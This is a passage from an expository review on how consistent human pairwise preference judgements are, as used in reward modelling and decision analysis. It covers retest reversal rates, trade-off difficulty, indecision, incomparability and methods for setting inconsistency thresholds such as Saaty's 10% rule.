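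A more flexible statistical model could account for some of this inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator their own noise scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful when someone has a weak but real preference, such as choosing one answer over another 75% of the time. But they object that a noise scale cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a judgement that depends on the wording of the question.

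### Repeating chatbot comparisons after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers more direct evidence, because its participants repeated the same comparisons. Each participant compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer in each pair with access to facts about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

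| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–75% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–78% |

The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.17, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Both the test and the intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 75 answers as independent when they came from only ten people.

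The 32% disagreement may also include cases where a participant preferred one response the first time and answered "about the same" the second time, which is not a reversal. The reversal rate is therefore at most 32%, which would be compatible with the 20% to 30% typical of choices between lotteries.

To train and test their models, the researchers kept only the 291 "much better" comparisons out of 821 usable judgements. Their best model predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% agreement in the retest. However, the highest accuracy a model could reach may be above the retest agreement, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally reliable, 73.9% agreement would imply that people make their more frequent choice 85% of the time, so a perfect model would be 85% accurate. If instead some choices were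 certain and the rest were random, a perfect model would be 74% accurate. The model may therefore be close to the limit or about 12 percentage points below it.

### The same choices on different screens

People may also change their answers because the same options are shown in a different format. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues had 31 people compare pairs of routes that a robot took past obstacles and a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. The researchers randomised the order of the three formats.

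Participants made the same choice in virtual reality and the view from above in 69.2% of cases, in virtual reality and the first-person video in 68.6%, and in the two videos in 67.0%. Nobody repeated the comparisons in the same format, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. It could be most of the disagreement, because participants' choices differed between the two videos about as often as between either video and virtual reality, and the disagreement rate of just over 30% is only slightly above the rates for repeated lottery choices.

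De Heuvel and colleagues also note that agreement varied considerably between participants. With 25 comparisons per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 9.6 points when comparing virtual reality with the view from above, so there is little sign of real differences between people. It was 14.2 points when comparing the two videos, so some people may have been more sensitive than others to that change of viewpoint.

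The direction of the changes is better evidence that the format mattered. When people's choices differed between formats, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct routes on a flat screen, even if the robot passed closer to the person. Random reversals would not favour one kind of route. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, because they had not controlled how the routes in each pair differed. A robot they trained on the virtual-reality choices kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for one trained on choices made with the view from above.

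Presentation can shift ratings of chatbot answers too. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters scored answers from PRISM that they either read or heard. The readers' average was within half a point of the original participants' scores, while the listeners' average was about 7 points higher. The readers and listeners were different people, so the result does not show that any individual would change their mind. But a dataset that mixed the two formats could make an answer look better only because people had heard it.

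## Reversals that a small cost difference does not explain

A threshold on the cost difference rests on the assumption that people reverse a choice because the two options are close in value. The kidney and lottery experiments mostly support this. But people also reverse choices because they have no real preference to report, change their minds over time, face a hard trade-off, feel torn between things they care about, or decide by a rule that the fitted model leaves out. A comparison can therefore be unreliable despite a large estimated cost difference, or dependable despite a tiny one.

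People can choose consistently even when the cost difference is tiny. Suppose the commuter in the journey example can buy the same train ticket from two websites, for 9 euros on one and 8.80 on the other. With a noise scale of 2 euros, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this 0.20 euro difference will lead the commuter to buy the cheaper ticket only 52% of the time and reverse the choice about half the time. In practice, almost anyone would buy the cheaper ticket every time, because the other has no advantage.

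### Measuring how hard a trade-off is

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* offers a measure that separates the two tickets from a real dilemma. Let *A* be the total value of the better option's advantages and *D* the total value of its disadvantages. The cost difference is A − D, and the ease of the comparison depends on

ratio = (A − D) / (A + D)

The ratio is 1 when the better option has no disadvantages and 0 when the advantages and disadvantages balance exactly. For the two tickets it is 1. The 9-euro train saves the commuter ten minutes, worth 5 euros, but costs 4 euros more than the bus, so the ratio for that choice is 1/9, or 0.11.

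For lotteries, the measure lines up the possible prizes from worst to best and compares them step by step. Take three lotteries from the paper:

- Lottery A pays $27 with a 25% chance and $3 otherwise.
- Lottery B pays $9 for certain.
- Lottery C pays $20 with a 20% chance and $3.20 otherwise.

A and B each pay $9 on average, $2.44 more than C's $6.56. In the worst 75% of cases, A pays 20 cents less than C, which lowers its average advantage by 15 cents. In the next 5%, A pays $27 and C still pays $3.20, which raises A's average advantage by $1.19. In the best 20%, A pays $7 more than C, which raises it by another $1.40. B pays $5.80 more than C in the worst 80% of cases and $11 less in the best 20%.

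| Comparison | Advantages | Disadvantages | Value difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | $2.59 | $0.15 | $2.44 | 0.89 |
| B against C | $4.64 | $2.20 | $2.44 | 0.36 |

The two comparisons have the same difference in value, but only choosing between B and C requires a person to give up much of one thing to get another.

This calculation assumes that people care only about the average payout. A cautious person would value the certain $9 more than lottery A. Under the paper's model, the utility curve that best fits the lottery data raises each prize to the power 0.6, and on that curve B's lead over C is about twice A's lead. Yet B against C is still the harder comparison, with a ratio of 0.50 compared with 0.79 for A's comparison. A comparison with a larger cost difference can therefore be less reliable.

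### Inconsistency at a fixed value difference

The researchers tested the measure on 10,420 observations. Each observation was the rate at which people contradicted themselves on one lottery problem. The rate was nearly 30% for the lowest ratios and 16% for the highest. In a regression, raising the ratio from 0 to 1 lowered inconsistency by 10 percentage points, or by 11 points with the value difference held fixed. The result was the same whichever of four theories of risky choice they used to calculate that difference. By this estimate, people would contradict themselves about 6 percentage points more often on B against C than on A against C for the lotteries in the table.

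The ratio explained only about 10% of the variation between problems, and adding the value difference raised this to 11%. The repeats came one right after another, so these rates probably understate how often people would reverse their choices after a delay.

The regression also cannot hold each person's own value difference fixed, because the researchers estimated one utility curve for everybody, and two lotteries that are far apart on that curve may be close for a particular person. In another of their experiments, the researchers knew every value difference exactly, because participants chose phone plans for a fictional customer whose data use they knew and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan. In that experiment, moving from a ratio of 0 to 1 lowered inconsistency by 19 points, whether or not the regression included the value difference.

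This is good evidence that trade-offs matter at a given value difference, but not that closeness is unimportant, because the value differences in the phone experiment varied little. For plans with two features, they were always about $3.84 or $5.76. In a third experiment, on payments at different dates, larger value differences did make people more consistent, although the ratio still lowered inconsistency by 17 points with the value difference held fixed.

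An analyst who uses a single threshold on the cost difference would therefore treat some comparisons as equally dependable when they are not. If the options have a short list of known features, the analyst can calculate the ratio and require a larger cost difference where the trade-off is harder. This is much more difficult for two chatbot replies, which have no given list of features and weights.

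### People torn between priorities

Some trade-offs are hard because both sides matter a great deal. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider a person who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley. The person wants both to protect their family and to save as many people as possible, and may be unable to say which matters more. Someone may also be unable to choose whether the trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but only because neither matters.

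The cost difference can be small both when a person is indifferent and when they are in conflict. To tell these cases apart, Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each option separately, weighting each priority by its importance. A person is indifferent if the total evidence is below one threshold. They are in conflict if the total reaches that threshold but the difference between the two sides, divided by the total, is below a second threshold. For simple lists of features, this ratio is the one that measures the difficulty of a trade-off. The table uses invented values and sets both thresholds at 0.25, as in one of Flanigan and Si's simulations.

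| Evidence for the first option | Evidence for the second | Total | Cost difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.04 | In conflict |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Prefers the first |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | In conflict |

A threshold on the cost difference cannot separate the top two rows. It also puts the bottom two in the wrong order, because the person has a clear preference at a difference of 0.08 but is torn at 0.15.

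Some evidence indicates that people experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney comparisons. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews, and eight people showed these signs in at least two of their three comparisons. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs are only suggestive, because people asked to think aloud may go back and forth before reaching a firm decision.

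How a torn person answers when forced to choose matters as much as the conflict itself. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates with five features and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the simulated answers. The simulated people followed that model except when they were indifferent or in conflict. Flanigan and Si then measured how much value the learned decision rule lost, as a share of the value at stake.

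| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Answering by coin flip when undecided distorted the model least on average, although it would produce the most reversals. A person who instead always favours candidates like themselves would appear perfectly consistent on those questions but distort the model more. A low reversal rate therefore does not show that an answer reflects the person's values.

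Some priorities also concern a whole series of decisions. A person who wants kidneys shared fairly between young and old patients might choose the younger patient the first time a comparison comes up and the older one the next time. An analyst would record a reversal, although the person followed a clear principle. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal some priorities of this kind. In one of their examples, a person cares almost entirely about equal shares and very slightly about family. A standard model would capture only the concern for family and always rank relatives first.

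### Letting people say that they are undecided

One remedy is to let people report indecision. In further simulations, Flanigan and Si compared people who could report indecision with people who had to choose. They measured the error in the learned weights, which add up to 1, by summing the absolute differences from the true weights. With moderate indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions when people could report being undecided. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices. When people reported indecision but the learner discarded those answers, the error was 0.34.

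The improvement in this test came at least partly from the information in "undecided" answers, because the forced choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and so were not distorted. If someone cannot choose between ten extra years of life for one patient and two dependents for another, the two must carry similar weight for that person. A forced choice between the same patients would be close to a coin flip and would reveal much less.

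Asking the simulated people to say whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no further difference to the speed of learning. At the highest levels of indecision, forced choices worked better than letting them report indecision. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, but real people might say "undecided" to save effort. An algorithm also picked the most useful questions, and the gains could be smaller with questions chosen at random.

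### Indifference and incomparability

Economists distinguish indifference, where two options are equally good, from incomparability, where a person cannot rank them at all. A small improvement to one option can help to tell the two cases apart. Suppose someone cannot choose between a fast, heavy laptop and a slow, light one. If the two are equally good, taking 10 euros off the price of the fast one should make the person prefer it. If the person still cannot choose, the laptops may be incomparable, and assigning a single cost to each would misrepresent the person's view.

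*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) presents a model that allows for incomparability. It gives each option several hidden utilities, such as one for speed and one for weight. Apart from random errors, a person rejects an option only if another is better on every utility, and otherwise keeps both. The model estimates the utilities with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for learning functions whose shape is unknown. With only one utility, the model's formula for a choice between two options is the same as Thurstone's.

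Benavoli and colleagues tested it on five datasets with three measured outcomes for each item, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed objects. They treated one item as preferred if it was better on all three outcomes and the two as incomparable otherwise. Standard preference models cannot use incomparable pairs, so for these models the researchers forced a choice, either by flipping a coin or by picking the item that was better on two of the three outcomes.

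The new model predicted between 88% and 93% of the results correctly. The best-known standard model predicted 74% to 84% correctly when conflicts were settled by coin flips, and 83% to 93% when they were settled by the two-out-of-three rule. With that rule, it was more accurate than the new model on one dataset, Slump (93% against 91%). Forcing a choice is therefore less harmful when people settle conflicts by a consistent rule that the model can learn.

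No people took part in these tests, and the researchers built the data in a way that favours their model. They counted two items as incomparable even if one was far better on two outcomes and only slightly worse on the third, where most people would probably have a clear preference. Only the new model had to predict incomparability. If the test answers included coin flips, the standard models could not have predicted them, which would account for part of the gap. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary preference model works well if people resolve conflicts by weighing the outcomes against each other. The improvement from their model therefore depends on how often people do not weigh outcomes this way.

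### Rules of thumb

People may also use simple rules that make an analyst's estimate of the cost difference wrong. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews about kidney allocation. Some participants considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted the features in favour of each patient and chose the one with more.

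A linear cost function, which adds the same amount for every extra dependent, cannot represent the yes-or-no rule. Suppose that having any dependents is worth 3 noise units to a person, and that a linear model fitted to their answers gives each dependent a weight of 1 unit. The model then makes opposite errors in two comparisons:

- **One dependent against none.** The estimated difference is 1 unit, which implies a reversal rate of 39%. The true difference is 3 units, and the person reverses only 9% of the time.
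- **Four dependents against one.** The estimated difference is 3 units, which implies a reversal rate of 9%. The true difference is zero, and the person reverses half the time.

An analyst with a threshold of 2 units would distrust the dependable answer and fully trust the coin flip.

Counting features causes a similar problem because it ignores how large each advantage is. The phone-plan experiment in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* provides weak evidence that people do this. In 99 tests, the researchers merged two advantages or two disadvantages of the better plan into one of the same total value, which changes neither the cost difference nor the ratio. On average, people chose the better plan less often after its advantages were merged and more often after its disadvantages were merged, as they would if they were counting. Only one of the 99 tests was statistically significant.

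Counting features could also explain part of the instability in the larger kidney study. In its two hardest comparisons, four features favoured each patient, so a person who only counted features would find a tie, however large the estimated cost difference.

Cousins and colleagues propose a model that first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for instance by considering only whether a patient has any dependents rather than how many, and then combines the simplified features with a rule such as Bradley–Terry. They report that it predicted kidney allocation choices at least as well as earlier models. Apparent reversals caused by a wrong rule in the model disappear once the model contains the right one, unlike reversals caused by a real conflict between priorities. An analyst who finds reversals at large estimated cost differences therefore has reason to check the cost function before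 attributing them to the person.

### Circular choices and the case for one ordering

All this might suggest that people have no single ordering for a preference model to recover. Circular choices would be the most direct evidence, but they are rarer than they seem. Regenwetter and colleagues, who described the advisor with three meeting places, test for them with a simple inequality. For options A, B and C, they in effect add up how often a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Any ranking without ties agrees with at least one of these three choices and at most two. If every answer follows some ranking, even one that changes from day to day, then

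1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The advisor made each of the three choices two-thirds of the time, so her total is exactly 2 and her answers pass. If she had made each choice 75% of the time, the total would be 2.25, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

The test is easy to pass with three options, since three probabilities drawn at random would pass two-thirds of the time. It gets harder with more options because every set of three has to pass. Passing does not show that a person has one stable ordering, since the advisor passes with three different rankings.

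The trade-off model gives better support for a single ordering. It assumes that each option has one fixed value and that people choose the better option more than half the time, with errors that depend on the ratio. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in choice rates was predictable by combining several models with a neural network. The trade-off model captured about 90% of that predictable variation for lotteries, 99% for delayed payments and 70% for phone plans. Much apparently erratic behaviour is therefore compatible with a stable ordering, but these results cannot establish that each individual has one, because the choice rates combine many people's answers.

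The trade-off model keeps the ordering by dropping the Bradley–Terry rule that the cost difference alone determines reliability. If the commuter always buys the 8.80-euro ticket instead of the 9-euro one, a Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with a cost difference many times larger than the noise. It would then predict that the commuter almost always chooses the cheaper train over the bus as well. But a commuter who chooses the 9-euro train over the bus 62% of the time would hardly choose the train more often if it were 20 cents cheaper. If someone usually prefers A to B and B to C, the trade-off model requires only that they choose A over C at least as reliably as they make the less reliable of those two choices. The commuter can therefore be certain about the tickets and unsure about the bus while keeping the same ordering.

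## How an inconsistency threshold is set

To set an inconsistency threshold, an analyst measures how often people reverse their choices at different cost differences and finds the difference at which reversals become acceptably rare. The analyst can also calculate the threshold with a formula from the Bradley–Terry model. This requires less data, but the result is inaccurate when people do not follow the model, for example because a trade-off is hard or because they use a rule of thumb that the cost function does not include.

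### From repeated comparisons to a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a cost function to comparisons that people answered once.
2. Use this function to calculate the cost differences in a separate set of comparisons, which people answered twice.
3. Group the repeated comparisons by cost difference and plot the reversal rate of each group.
4. Choose a tolerated reversal rate, *r*.
5. Read off the cost difference at which the curve falls to *r*. This is the threshold.
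6. Check the threshold on further repeats that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose a transport researcher has 500 repeated comparisons between journeys, with these invented results:

| Cost difference (euros) | Repeats | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100 | 47 | 47% |
| 2–4 | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 4–6 | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 6–8 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 8–10 | 100 | 2 | 2% |

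If the researcher tolerates a reversal rate of 20%, the threshold lies between 3 and 5 euros, the midpoints of the second and third groups. A straight line between the reversal rates at those midpoints crosses 20% at about 4.3 euros.

The researcher then collects new repeats, preferably of different comparisons. If the threshold is right, people should reverse about 20% of their judgements when the cost difference is near 4.3 euros, and fewer when it is larger. The new repeats should also come from new people if the threshold is meant for people outside the original sample.

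With a cost function, an analyst can pool a few repeats from each of many comparisons. Without one, the analyst could repeat every comparison until its reliability was clear, but this would take far too many answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines people's votes on which of two AI models gives better answers. When the votes split 60–40 or more evenly, detecting a preference reliably takes hundreds of them.

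### The formula under the Bradley–Terry model

If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the analyst can calculate the threshold from the noise scale. Setting the reversal rate, 2p(1 − p), equal to *r* gives a quadratic equation:

p² − p + r/2 = 0

The larger solution is the probability of choosing the better option at the threshold:

p* = (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

(The smaller solution is the probability of choosing the worse one.) In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the cost difference divided by the noise scale *s*, so

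threshold = s × ln(p* / (1 − p*))

The last column of the table gives the threshold for the commuter in the journey example, whose noise scale is 2 euros.

| Tolerated reversal rate | p* | Threshold in noise scales | Threshold in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 95% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 89% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 82% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 72% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The tolerated rate applies to comparisons exactly at the threshold, and the average rate for comparisons above it is lower. If the commuter's cost differences are spread evenly between 0 and 10 euros, comparisons above a threshold of 3.0 euros have an average reversal rate of about 10%, although the rate at 3.0 euros is 30%. An analyst who wants an average of 10% should therefore use 3.0 euros, which keeps 70% of the comparisons. The 5.8 euros that the table gives for a rate of 10% would keep only 42%.

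No general principle determines the right value of *r*. One precedent is the just-noticeable difference in perception research, which is the smallest difference between two lights or sounds that people can reliably detect. Researchers often define it as the difference at which people are right 75% of the time. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* offers the same idea as one explanation of why people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. A 75% chance of choosing the better option corresponds to a reversal rate of 37.5% and a threshold of 1.1 noise scales, or 2.2 euros for the commuter. Tolerating a 37.5% reversal rate is much more lenient than tolerating 10%.

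Careless answers also make the formula's threshold too low. If people answer 10% of questions at random, as "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes, the threshold for a 20% reversal rate rises from 2.1 to 2.6 noise scales, and the threshold for a 10% rate doubles from 2.9 to 5.8. With that many random answers, the reversal rate cannot fall below 9.5%, so no threshold exists for a lower rate. An analyst who plotted reversal rates from real repeated questions would see the curve level off near that minimum, but the formula gives a threshold for any tolerated rate between 0 and 50%.

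### Collecting enough repeats in the right places

Researchers often collect too few repeats to plot a curve. In *Video2World* (2026), which tests AI coding agents, each of 12 raters answered one comparison a second time, after at least eight other questions. The researchers did not announce the repeats, randomised the positions of the two options, and kept the repeats out of their Bradley–Terry fit, as the procedure above requires. Eight of the 12 repeat answers matched the originals, a disagreement rate of 33%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 61%, so the raters could have been fairly dependable or no better than chance. Some mismatches may not have been reversals, because raters could also call two options equivalent or both poor.

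The threshold remains uncertain even with larger samples. Suppose the true reversal rate in one group of comparisons is 20%. With 25 repeats, the standard error of the measured rate is 8 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error of that size in either direction is equivalent to moving the commuter's threshold from 4.1 euros to 3.2 or 5.4. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to 3.6–4.7 euros. The analyst can reduce the error further by fitting one smooth curve to all the groups, but must then assume the curve's shape.

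The repeats also have to cover a range of cost differences. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, the researchers searched for each participant's point of indifference between two options, then repeated one of the last choices in the search. Participants gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 29% reversal rate implies a typical cost difference of 1.5 noise scales. The choices were meant to be close to indifference, where the rate should approach 50%. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, or the choices may not have been as close as intended. Either way, repeats near indifference provide little information about where reversals become rare. Most repeats should fall around the expected threshold, with some well above it to show whether careless answers keep the reversal rate from falling further.

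A second judgement from a different person cannot replace a repeat judgement from the same person. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests automated scoring methods on political science studies, two judgements of the same pair of statements matched 75.2% of the time. The other 24.8% include differences of opinion between raters, so a threshold based on them would be too high.

The same data allow a rough check of the formula for p*. With a disagreement rate of 24.8%, the formula gives a p* of 85.5%, while the researchers calculate that no scoring method could match more than 87.1% of the judgements. Their figure is probably higher because most pairs had only two or three judgements, which inflates it just as it inflates response stability.

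### Costs without units and people with different noise

A threshold in euros is easy to interpret, but most costs have no natural unit. A difference of 2 points between two chatbot replies may be large in one reward model and trivial in another. The analyst therefore has to express the threshold as a multiple of the noise scale and recalculate it whenever the cost function changes.

Percentages do not solve the problem. The commuter's train costs 19 euros, including the value of travel time, and the bus costs 20, a difference of about 5%. If both journeys also required a 100-euro pass, they would cost 119 and 120 euros, a difference of less than 1%, but the Bradley–Terry model would predict the same choices.

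A single threshold for everyone also treats people unequally. Suppose one commuter has a noise scale of 1 euro and another has a noise scale of 3 euros. If the analyst assumes a scale of 2 euros for both and tolerates a reversal rate of 20%, the threshold is 4.1 euros. At that cost difference, the steadier commuter reverses 3% of choices and the noisier one 32%. Thresholds based on their own noise scales would be 2.1 and 6.2 euros. But setting individual thresholds requires many answers from each person, and some annotators answer only a few questions.

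Even when a person has given many answers, their noise scale may measure something other than inconsistency. In *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026) analysed four studies in which people divided money between two assets, each of which paid out in one of two equally likely outcomes. They fitted a model of risk preferences with a noise parameter to each person's choices. They then measured how far that person's choices contradicted each other and how much of the remaining misfit came from the model's assumptions about preferences.

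Both measures predicted the fitted noise. Even among people whose choices contained no detectable contradictions, those the model described poorly had higher noise estimates. A relationship estimated on three of the studies explained 82% of the variation in noise in the remaining study when it used both measures, compared with 33% when it used contradictions alone. A person with coherent but unusual preferences can therefore receive a high noise scale. The formula would then set a high threshold, and the analyst would discount answers that the person would have repeated.

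Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi also reduce the problem of units by dividing utility differences by the spread of utilities among the available options. In their tests, this removed about three-quarters of the variation in noise that arose only from the curvature of the utility function. Dividing by the spread does not remove the effect of a badly fitting model.

### When the cost difference comes from the answers being tested

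The procedure becomes circular if the analyst fits the cost function to the same answers that are used to test it. Suppose someone answers every comparison twice by flipping a coin, and the analyst estimates each cost difference from those two answers. The estimated difference will be large where the flips match and zero where they differ. The plot will then show reversals only at small cost differences, even though the person had no preferences. The larger kidney study avoided this by using separate answers for fitting and testing.

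Using separate data removes the circularity, but the estimates still contain error. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on the share of comparisons in which a fitted model's error is no larger than the true difference between the options. An error that small cannot reverse their order. The guaranteed share rises with the amount of data and with the number of comparisons that have a large true difference, so the guarantee is weakest where options are close.

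Errors in the estimates also flatten the curve. Suppose every estimated cost difference is 2 euros too high or 2 euros too low, with equal probability. Comparisons with an estimated difference of 6 euros then have a true difference of either 4 or 8 euros. With a noise scale of 2 euros, their average reversal rate is 12%, compared with 9% if the estimates were exact. The plot already includes this error because its horizontal axis shows estimated differences, but the formula omits it, which is another reason to check the formula's threshold on real repeats.

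Sometimes researchers know the difference in value between two options without fitting a model to people's choices. In *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, participants saw each pair of options four times per block of questions and made the same choice every time for 75% of pairs. They were more consistent when the expected rewards were further apart. This evidence is not circular, but it requires options with a known value, and people may still care about something besides the reward.

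### A test of tolerances on public budgets

In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked people in Israel how they would ideally divide a public budget, then had them choose between other budgets, two at a time. They wanted to find out which utility model, a rule for scoring a budget against a person's ideal, best described the choices. They measured the gap between options using the model they were testing.

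Different rules can favour different budgets. Suppose a person wants to give three ministries 40%, 30% and 30% of the money. Budget A gives them 55%, 35% and 10%, and budget B gives them 20%, 15% and 65%. One rule adds up the differences from the ideal, which come to 40 percentage points for A and 70 for B, so it favours A. Another rule scores each budget by the smallest fraction of its ideal amount that any ministry gets. That fraction is a third under A and a half under B, so this rule favours B.

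Each of ten polls with four budget items tested two of five such rules. Participants chose between ten pairs of budgets on which the two rules disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people followed the same rule every time. They then relaxed the test by also counting a choice as consistent with a rule if the chosen budget's utility under that rule was within 5%, 10% or 15% of the better budget's.

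| Tolerance | Participants fully consistent with a rule | Share of 708 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 296 | 41.8% |
| 5% | 299 | 42.2% |
| 10% | 302 | 42.7% |
| 15% | 322 | 45.5% |

The number of people consistent with a rule cannot fall as the tolerance grows, whether or not the rule is right. A choice that passes at 5% also passes at 10%, so nobody who was consistent becomes inconsistent. Once the tolerance exceeds the largest gap in the poll, everyone is fully consistent with every rule. Someone who flips a coin for all ten answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given rule. If the gaps in seven of the ten pairs fall within the tolerance, the chance is 1 in 8. Amster and colleagues stopped at 15% because few pairs in some polls had a larger gap.

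A rise in consistency therefore supports a rule only if it exceeds the rise that the same tolerance produces for random answers or for a rule known to be wrong. The size of a mistake also depends on the rule used to measure it. In the example above, choosing B is 75% worse than choosing A under the first rule, while choosing A is 33% worse than choosing B under the second.

A modest tolerance made only 26 of the 412 inconsistent participants consistent, which suggests that close options did not cause most of the deviations. However, the researchers had chosen pairs on which the two rules disagreed strongly, so there were few close pairs for the tolerance to affect. The participants also did not repeat the ten comparisons, so the results don't show who made random mistakes and who consistently followed some other rule.

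In another poll, Amster and colleagues used a gap that did not depend on any of these rules. One budget in each pair was random, and the other was part of the way from it to the participant's ideal. When the second budget was 10% of the way to the ideal, participants chose it 77% of the time. At 20% they chose it 90% of the time, and at every larger distance the share was between 85% and 93%. Each figure comes from only 71 to 142 answers, so the small differences from 20% onward may be due to chance.

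This looks like a threshold between 10% and 20% of the way to the ideal, above which a steady error rate of about 10% remains. An error rate of 10% would imply a reversal rate of up to 18%, so an analyst who insisted on a reversal rate of at most 10% might find no gap large enough. The same thing happens when people answer some questions at random. Some of these "errors" may be real preferences, though, because a person may have a reason to prefer a budget further from their ideal.

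### Saaty's 10% rule

The best-known threshold for inconsistent comparisons applies to a whole table of answers at once. Thomas Saaty proposed it in 1977 for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision-making method in which people state how many times better or more important one option is than another, on a scale up to 9. The students who compared criteria for choosing a car gave answers of this kind, and Saaty's threshold also tests whether the stated ratios fit together.

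Ágoston and Csató (2026), in *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, set out the calculation. For a table of *n* options, the inconsistency index is

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that equals *n* if all the answers fit together and is larger if they do not. Dividing CI by its average for tables of random answers gives the consistency ratio. Under Saaty's rule, the analyst accepts a table if the ratio is below 10% and otherwise asks the person to revise some answers.

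Ágoston and Csató show that the cut-off becomes less clear when some comparisons are missing. In their example, a person says that A is 2 times as good as B, B is 4 times as good as C, C is 2 times as good as D, and A is 5 times as good as D. The first three answers imply that A is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 times as good as D, which conflicts with the fourth. Ágoston and Csató fill in the two missing comparisons with the values that make the table as consistent as possible, which gives a CI of 0.0284.

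Random tables with two gaps have an average CI of 0.306, so the ratio is 9.3% and the table passes. But the average depends on where the gaps are. For random tables with the same arrangement of gaps as this one, the average is 0.265, so the ratio rises to 10.7% and the table fails.

All four answers in this example agree with the order A, B, C, D, so a Bradley–Terry analyst, who uses only which option won, would see no conflict. Saaty's rule can reject a table because of the stated ratios even if no choice contradicts another. It can also accept a table in which some answers are effectively random, because a person who answers consistently once might still answer the close comparisons differently the next day. The rule can be applied without repeating any questions, but the consistency ratio does not show which answers would change if they were repeated.

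Brunelli and Corrente (2025), in *Do Inconsistency Indices Measure Inconsistency of Preferences?*, object to interpreting a ratio of 10% as a tenth of the inconsistency of random answers. The accepted requirements for an inconsistency index only ensure that it ranks tables from less to more inconsistent. If three tables score 1, 2 and 6, the third is the most inconsistent, but the step from 2 to 6 need not be a larger increase than the step from 1 to 2. Squaring the index, for instance, would leave the ranking unchanged but turn a ratio of 10% into one of 1% or less.

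One proposed remedy is to ask the analyst which increases in inconsistency are equally serious, then choose an index that matches those judgements. A given family of indices may not contain a match, and it does in only one of the proposal's two worked examples. A tolerated reversal rate avoids the difficulty because it is a proportion of actual answers. A rate of 10% means that one in ten repeated answers differs from the first.

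Another objection is that 10% has no connection to how accurate the results need to be. In *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024) base the threshold on the error that the analyst will accept in the final weights. They simulated comparisons of five options with known weights between 1 and 9, and raised or lowered every answer by a fixed percentage. For each percentage, they searched for the changes that caused the largest error in the final weights and for those that gave the lowest score on a consistency index. This index differs from Saaty's and has a maximum of 1, for perfect consistency. The resulting threshold is 0.94 for an error of 10%, 0.87 for 20% and 0.76 for 50%.

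A score above the threshold does not guarantee the intended accuracy. A person who doubles the importance of one option in every comparison is perfectly consistent but gives that option the wrong weight. The simulation shows only that small errors cannot push the score below the threshold, so a low score means the errors are large.

### Minimum differences in existing preference models

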